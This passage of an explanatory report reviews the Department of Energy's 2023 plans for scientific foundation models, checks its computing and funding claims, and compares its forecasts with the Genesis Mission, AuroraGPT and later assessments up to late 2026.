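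Funding for the Genesis Mission was still uncertain a year after its launch. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reported commitments of more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry. Some of the industry share is computing time and access to AI models rather than cash, and a commitment by an agency is not a new appropriation. Other research may lose funding, since Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, noted that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to it.

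For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November, which capped Genesis-related work in three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. Meanwhile, DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

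| Programme or proposal | Amount per year | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exascale Computing Project | $257 million on average | Completed |
| Six campaigns of the same size | $1.5 billion on average | One reading of the 2023 request |
| FASST bill, 2024 | $2.4 billion | Never became law |
| White House request for DOE's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
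| Senate draft for Genesis-related work, 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Awaiting a final agreement |

The Senate draft would provide about 1.8 times the exascale project's yearly average, before adjusting for inflation. That would meet the 2023 request on the modest reading, but cover less than a third of it on the ambitious one. The funding would also last only a year, whereas Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "a decade-long endeavor" and could not reach its full scale without Congress.

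## What did the workshops propose for large foundation models?

The Davis workshop discussed foundation models in late July 2022, two years after GPT-3 and four months before ChatGPT. The resulting chapter mostly reflects the state of the field at that time. Argonne National Laboratory printed a sidebar containing a paragraph that GPT-3 wrote when asked what AI means for the US and DOE's mission. The paragraph is bland and its last sentence is ungrammatical, but in 2022 it was a fair demonstration of a program that could write on request.

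The foundation-model chapter doesn't mention ChatGPT or GPT-4. ChatGPT appears in the executive summary and the ethics chapter, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, appears in the introduction, because the writers and editors were still working on the text that spring. Their remarks about public alarm over chatbots therefore show what worried them in 2023, not what participants discussed at Davis. The foundation-model chapter also changed after July 2022, since it cites a Microsoft weather model from January 2023.

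### How a foundation model learns

Developers train a foundation model in two stages. In the first, called self-supervised training, they hide part of each example, such as a word in a text, and have the model predict it. Completing "the capital of France is" takes some grammar and a fact, and the original text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. In the second stage, developers adapt the model to a particular task with a much smaller set of examples. Argonne National Laboratory argued that this approach would suit DOE, which has vast stores of unlabelled data but few expert-labelled examples.

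Scientific data are harder to learn from than text. For example, a simulation of airflow produces a grid of numbers giving the air's speed and direction at every point. If developers train a model to predict a hidden point, it can get close by averaging the neighbouring points while learning almost nothing about how air moves. Chemists often represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, but its behaviour also depends on how it folds in three dimensions. Measurements may also have long gaps between them.

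The chapter calls for new ways to represent such data, and for prediction tasks that could be used to train models on materials or fluids, much as language models are trained by predicting missing words. It describes the right tasks for molecular design as "unknown".

A substitute for predicting hidden words is easier to find in some sciences. Proteins and DNA are sequences, so a developer can hide one unit and train a model to predict it, and researchers had built models of both by 2021. A weather model can learn by predicting the atmosphere's state some hours later. The chapter cites all three kinds of model, yet it states that foundation models for science, outside images and text, had "yet to be demonstrated". That doubt was more reasonable for the data that set DOE apart, such as simulations of exploding or burning matter.

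In the chapter's most concrete example, Luc Peterson led a project at Livermore to predict the results of experiments in which lasers compress a capsule of fusion fuel. The team trained a neural network on 30,000 approximate simulations that took little computing power and varied nine features of the design. It then adjusted the network using 19 real experiments at the Omega laser in Rochester, New York. The adjusted network predicted later experiments with significantly lower error than the simulations alone.

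In this method, called transfer learning, the network learns the general shape of a problem from data that are easy to produce, then uses the data that are harder to get only to correct what it learned. Nineteen experiments could not have covered the problem by themselves, since testing every combination of nine features at just two settings each would take 512.

But the Livermore network learned one task from one kind of simulation, with the answer supplied for every simulation, so it was not a foundation model. The example is good evidence that the second stage of training can work with very few experiments. It doesn't help answer the harder question of whether broad training on many kinds of scientific data would produce a model worth adapting. A team at Waseda University in Japan had come a little closer to testing this in 2020, when it combined 14 data sources from ten materials projects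 and trained a single network to predict more than 40 quantities.

### Digital experts, coupled to simulations

The chapter set two "grand challenges". The first was to build digital subject-matter experts, meaning foundation models with something like a specialist's command of one scientific domain. Each would learn from everything DOE had on its subject: simulation output, experimental results, old datasets, simulation codes and the published literature. Scientists could ask a model to predict how a physical system would evolve, propose a design, or find published measurements that contradict each other. Another hope was that the models would help pass knowledge on to junior staff.

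The second challenge was to connect several of these models to conventional simulations. A simulation might use a model to replace a slow physics calculation, or a model might generate designs for the simulation to test. The two are hard to combine, partly because foundation models can run on low-precision numbers, whereas simulations usually need high precision. A simulation that calls a model at every step also has to wait for each output, so even short delays add up.

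Both challenges depend on replacing one model per task with a single model that many teams share, which was also the organisers' main argument for large campaigns. In later slides, Stevens and colleagues suggested that sufficiently powerful foundation models might drive many of the uses imagined in the report. The other five AI approaches would then partly become applications of this one. The same slides quote researchers who had tried GPT-4 in chemistry and physics and found it "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to", and such frequent errors would make it a poor basis for controlling a reactor.

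### Did DOE have the computing power?

Argonne National Laboratory claimed that by late 2023, Frontier and Aurora alone would have "nearly five times the computational capacity of OpenAI's system". OpenAI has not published the size of the machine it used to train GPT-4, and the report does not specify the measure of capacity.

The claim seems inconsistent with the report's own numbers. Frontier ran at 1.1 exaflops in double precision, the standard for simulations, and Aurora was supposed to provide twice that, for a total of 3.3. If that was five times OpenAI's capacity, OpenAI's machine would have run at about 0.7 exaflops. But the sentence before the claim describes that machine as exascale, which means at least one exaflop. A comparison in the lower precision used for AI might have given a different ratio.

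The date was also wrong, because Aurora did not open to researchers until January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025). Aurora took first place in a mixed-precision test that is closer to AI work, but it reached only about 1.0 exaflops in the standard double-precision ranking, slightly less than Frontier.

A better test is how long Frontier would need to train a model like OpenAI's. Frontier has 37,632 accelerators, the chips that do most of its arithmetic, and each can perform at most 383 trillion low-precision operations a second. Real training runs get only part of that. The report includes a useful check: Nvidia and Microsoft trained their Megatron-Turing model at about 380 petaflops on 480 machines. With eight chips in each machine and a peak of 312 trillion operations a second per chip, they got about 32% of the maximum.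 At 30%, Frontier would manage:

37,632 × 383 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 4.3 × 10^18 operations a second

Training a large language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Outsiders estimate around 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, though OpenAI has never confirmed a figure.

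| Model | Operations | All of Frontier | 5% of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 20 hours | 17 days |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 54 days | about 3 years |

By this calculation, DOE had a machine that could train a model of GPT-4's size if nothing broke and the first attempt worked. The calculation leaves out the many smaller runs that developers make before a big one. Scientists across the country share Frontier, so giving one team the entire machine for two months would have stopped everyone else's work on it. Even 5% is a large share for a single project.

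Training a large foundation model requires data and people as well as computing time. The estimate of computing time assumes a few hundred billion tokens of clean, usable data. The web supplies this for text, but nobody had assembled it for fields such as fusion. Argonne noted that AI research groups in industry increasingly had more than a thousand members, while DOE would have to build teams in which many of the scientists knew little about AI or even computing.

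### Risks, and which of them had a research plan

One of the Davis sessions was titled "Emerging Threats in the AI Era", so the organisers had put AI's dangers on the agenda before ChatGPT made them a public concern. Argonne published no notes from the session.

The most basic warning is that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything built on it. The chapter quotes Rishi Bommasani and other researchers, who observed that shared models become "singular points of failure." Argonne National Laboratory promised that the two grand challenges would produce "key controls" to limit risk and detect threats to security and accuracy, but none of the six lines of research the chapter lists for building the digital experts is about controls.

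Poisoned data got slightly more attention. An attacker or a careless contributor could add records that cause the trained model to make errors, and a model trained on data from all over DOE would have many contributors. The introduction raises the problem and refers to the mathematics chapter, where the proposed work on evaluating models would address part of it.

The chapter warned that models for security, biomedicine and healthcare could "spread harm and pose a national threat". It called for government agencies to develop such models jointly, and gave the hypothetical example of using one to counter a pathogen designed with AI. But a model capable enough to help defend against pathogens might also help an attacker. This was the most serious risk in the chapter and the least developed, with no proposed test for dangerous biological knowledge and no rules on who could use the model. The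 instruction to develop tests came from President Biden's order of October 2023.

The workshops proposed a research plan for validating large foundation models. The mathematics chapter calls for models that estimate their own uncertainty, ways to measure how much a model's answers depend on its inputs and assumptions, and checks against independent data or human judgement. The software chapter also proposes large evaluation suites for science, energy and security.

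The plan would require a lot of computing power. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several versions of a model and measure how much their outputs differ. Training ten versions of a GPT-4-sized model would take the entire Frontier supercomputer about a year and a half. The report acknowledges that checking whether models can be trusted could use more computing power than anything else.

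The report covers ethics in a chapter that is mostly about workforce. The ethics passages draw on the earlier AI@DOE roundtables, where participants had asked for an advisory framework to guide AI research. The chapter criticizes public statements on AI, which it says tend to offer broad principles and neglect the tools for applying them. It recommends that a future framework include practical guidance but does not provide any itself.

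### The forecasts against the record

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asked the Davis participants to plan for 1–3 years, 3–5 years and 10 years or more. The chapter gives forecasts for the first two periods and for 10 and 20 years.

| Counting from 2023 | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 years | Prototypes with millions to billions of parameters in a few fields; promising ways to represent and learn from data in one or two | Model size reached; less evidence on data other than text |
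| 3–5 years | First demonstrations and theory of robust training; routine training of larger models | Period just starting |
| 10 years | First digital subject-matter experts, linked to simulations; first security uses | Due in 2033 |
| 20 years | Digital experts across DOE; wide use of auditable "offensive/defensive" applications | Due in 2043 |

In its first forecast, the chapter cautiously predicted scientific prototypes at least a hundred times smaller than existing foundation models, which it says had hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

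The laboratories' best-known attempt at a large foundation model for science is AuroraGPT, which Rick Stevens leads at Argonne with Ian Foster, another contributor to the 2023 report. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* presents it as a pilot for the general-purpose scientific models that DOE's AI plans had called for. According to Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025), Argonne pays for it from its internal research budget. The eventual goal is a model that can reason about many kinds of scientific data and "generate novel insights".

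Going by its name, one version, AuroraGPT-7B-2T, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's total. An idealised Frontier could do that in five and a half hours, so the model's small size was evidently not due to a lack of raw computing power.

AuroraGPT also does not settle whether the method works beyond text. ALCF's *LLMs on Aurora* (2025) lists structured data from fields such as fusion and climate among the planned training data, but the only ready-made collection it names is Dolma, which consists largely of web pages, papers and computer code.

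In December 2025, the National Academies published a broader assessment, *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation*. The committee found that models developed for language and images "struggle to transfer directly" to simulations that must obey physical laws. It also concluded that foundation models have no equivalent of the established methods for validating simulations. This is discouraging two and a half years after the 2023 report, which had a fuller plan for validation than for any other risk.

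The committee was more optimistic about combining foundation models with conventional simulations, the second grand challenge, and advised DOE to make this a priority. To train a model and a simulation together, software has to calculate how a small change in the model would alter the simulation's result. The committee pointed out that most DOE codes are written in Fortran, C or C++ and do not expose the information needed for this calculation. Changing them would be tedious, but it is probably a better use of money than building another language model.

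### Would industry have done it anyway?

In the 2023 report, Argonne National Laboratory argued for building models inside DOE because the commercial community would "not adequately" address the need for training tasks suited to materials, fluids and similar problems. Elsewhere, the chapter goes further and states that only DOE was fully positioned to build foundation models for fusion, the nuclear stockpile, climate preparedness and biology.

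The broader version of the claim was already doubtful in 2023. Google DeepMind had built AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and later won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Microsoft researchers had helped build the weather model that the chapter cites. AlphaFold is more specialised than a foundation model, but in both cases company researchers had found good ways to train models on scientific data. Companies' general-purpose models have since produced new results in mathematics, where text is enough to state a problem and others can check the proof.

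AlphaFold and the weather model also learned from public data, which helps DOE's case. AlphaFold used protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, many of them at DOE's X-ray facilities. No such public collection exists for weapons tests, and companies have little commercial reason to create one. They also have less need than DOE to prove that a model is reliable enough to certify a weapon component.

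The National Academies committee accepted this argument. It acknowledged that DOE could not match the money or head start of companies such as Microsoft and Google, and struggled to compete on salaries. But it concluded that private interests would not meet the government's needs, and that DOE should develop models in the areas where it had an advantage. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, similarly found that many of the mission's goals would need specially built models.

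Neither source shows that DOE should train large general models from scratch, and it has increasingly relied on companies for them. According to 01net's *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*, Argonne runs a service for researchers that offers open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside AuroraGPT. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported in May 2026 that the start-up Reflection AI would supply models to the national laboratories.

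Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in August, is the clearest break with the 2023 plan. The model is meant to carry out scientific computing tasks, and anyone will be able to download and adapt it. Arcee AI (2026), the company developing it, is to find the computing power, prepare the data and train the model. The laboratories will supply scientific material, define the tasks and check the results.

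This is a sensible division of labour for a model that works mainly with text and code, since it leaves DOE's scientists with the parts that only they can do. But it depends on data being ready. DOE set 14 August as the first deadline for offers of basic training data and 28 August for delivery, which is too soon to create a tidy dataset, though long enough to hand over an existing one. The National Academies committee had found that DOE's datasets came in a jumble of formats, mostly put together ad hoc. The arrangement also doesn't cover the hardest part of the 2023 proposal, a model that learns from classified records or raw simulation fields. The laboratories would still have to do most of that work themselves.
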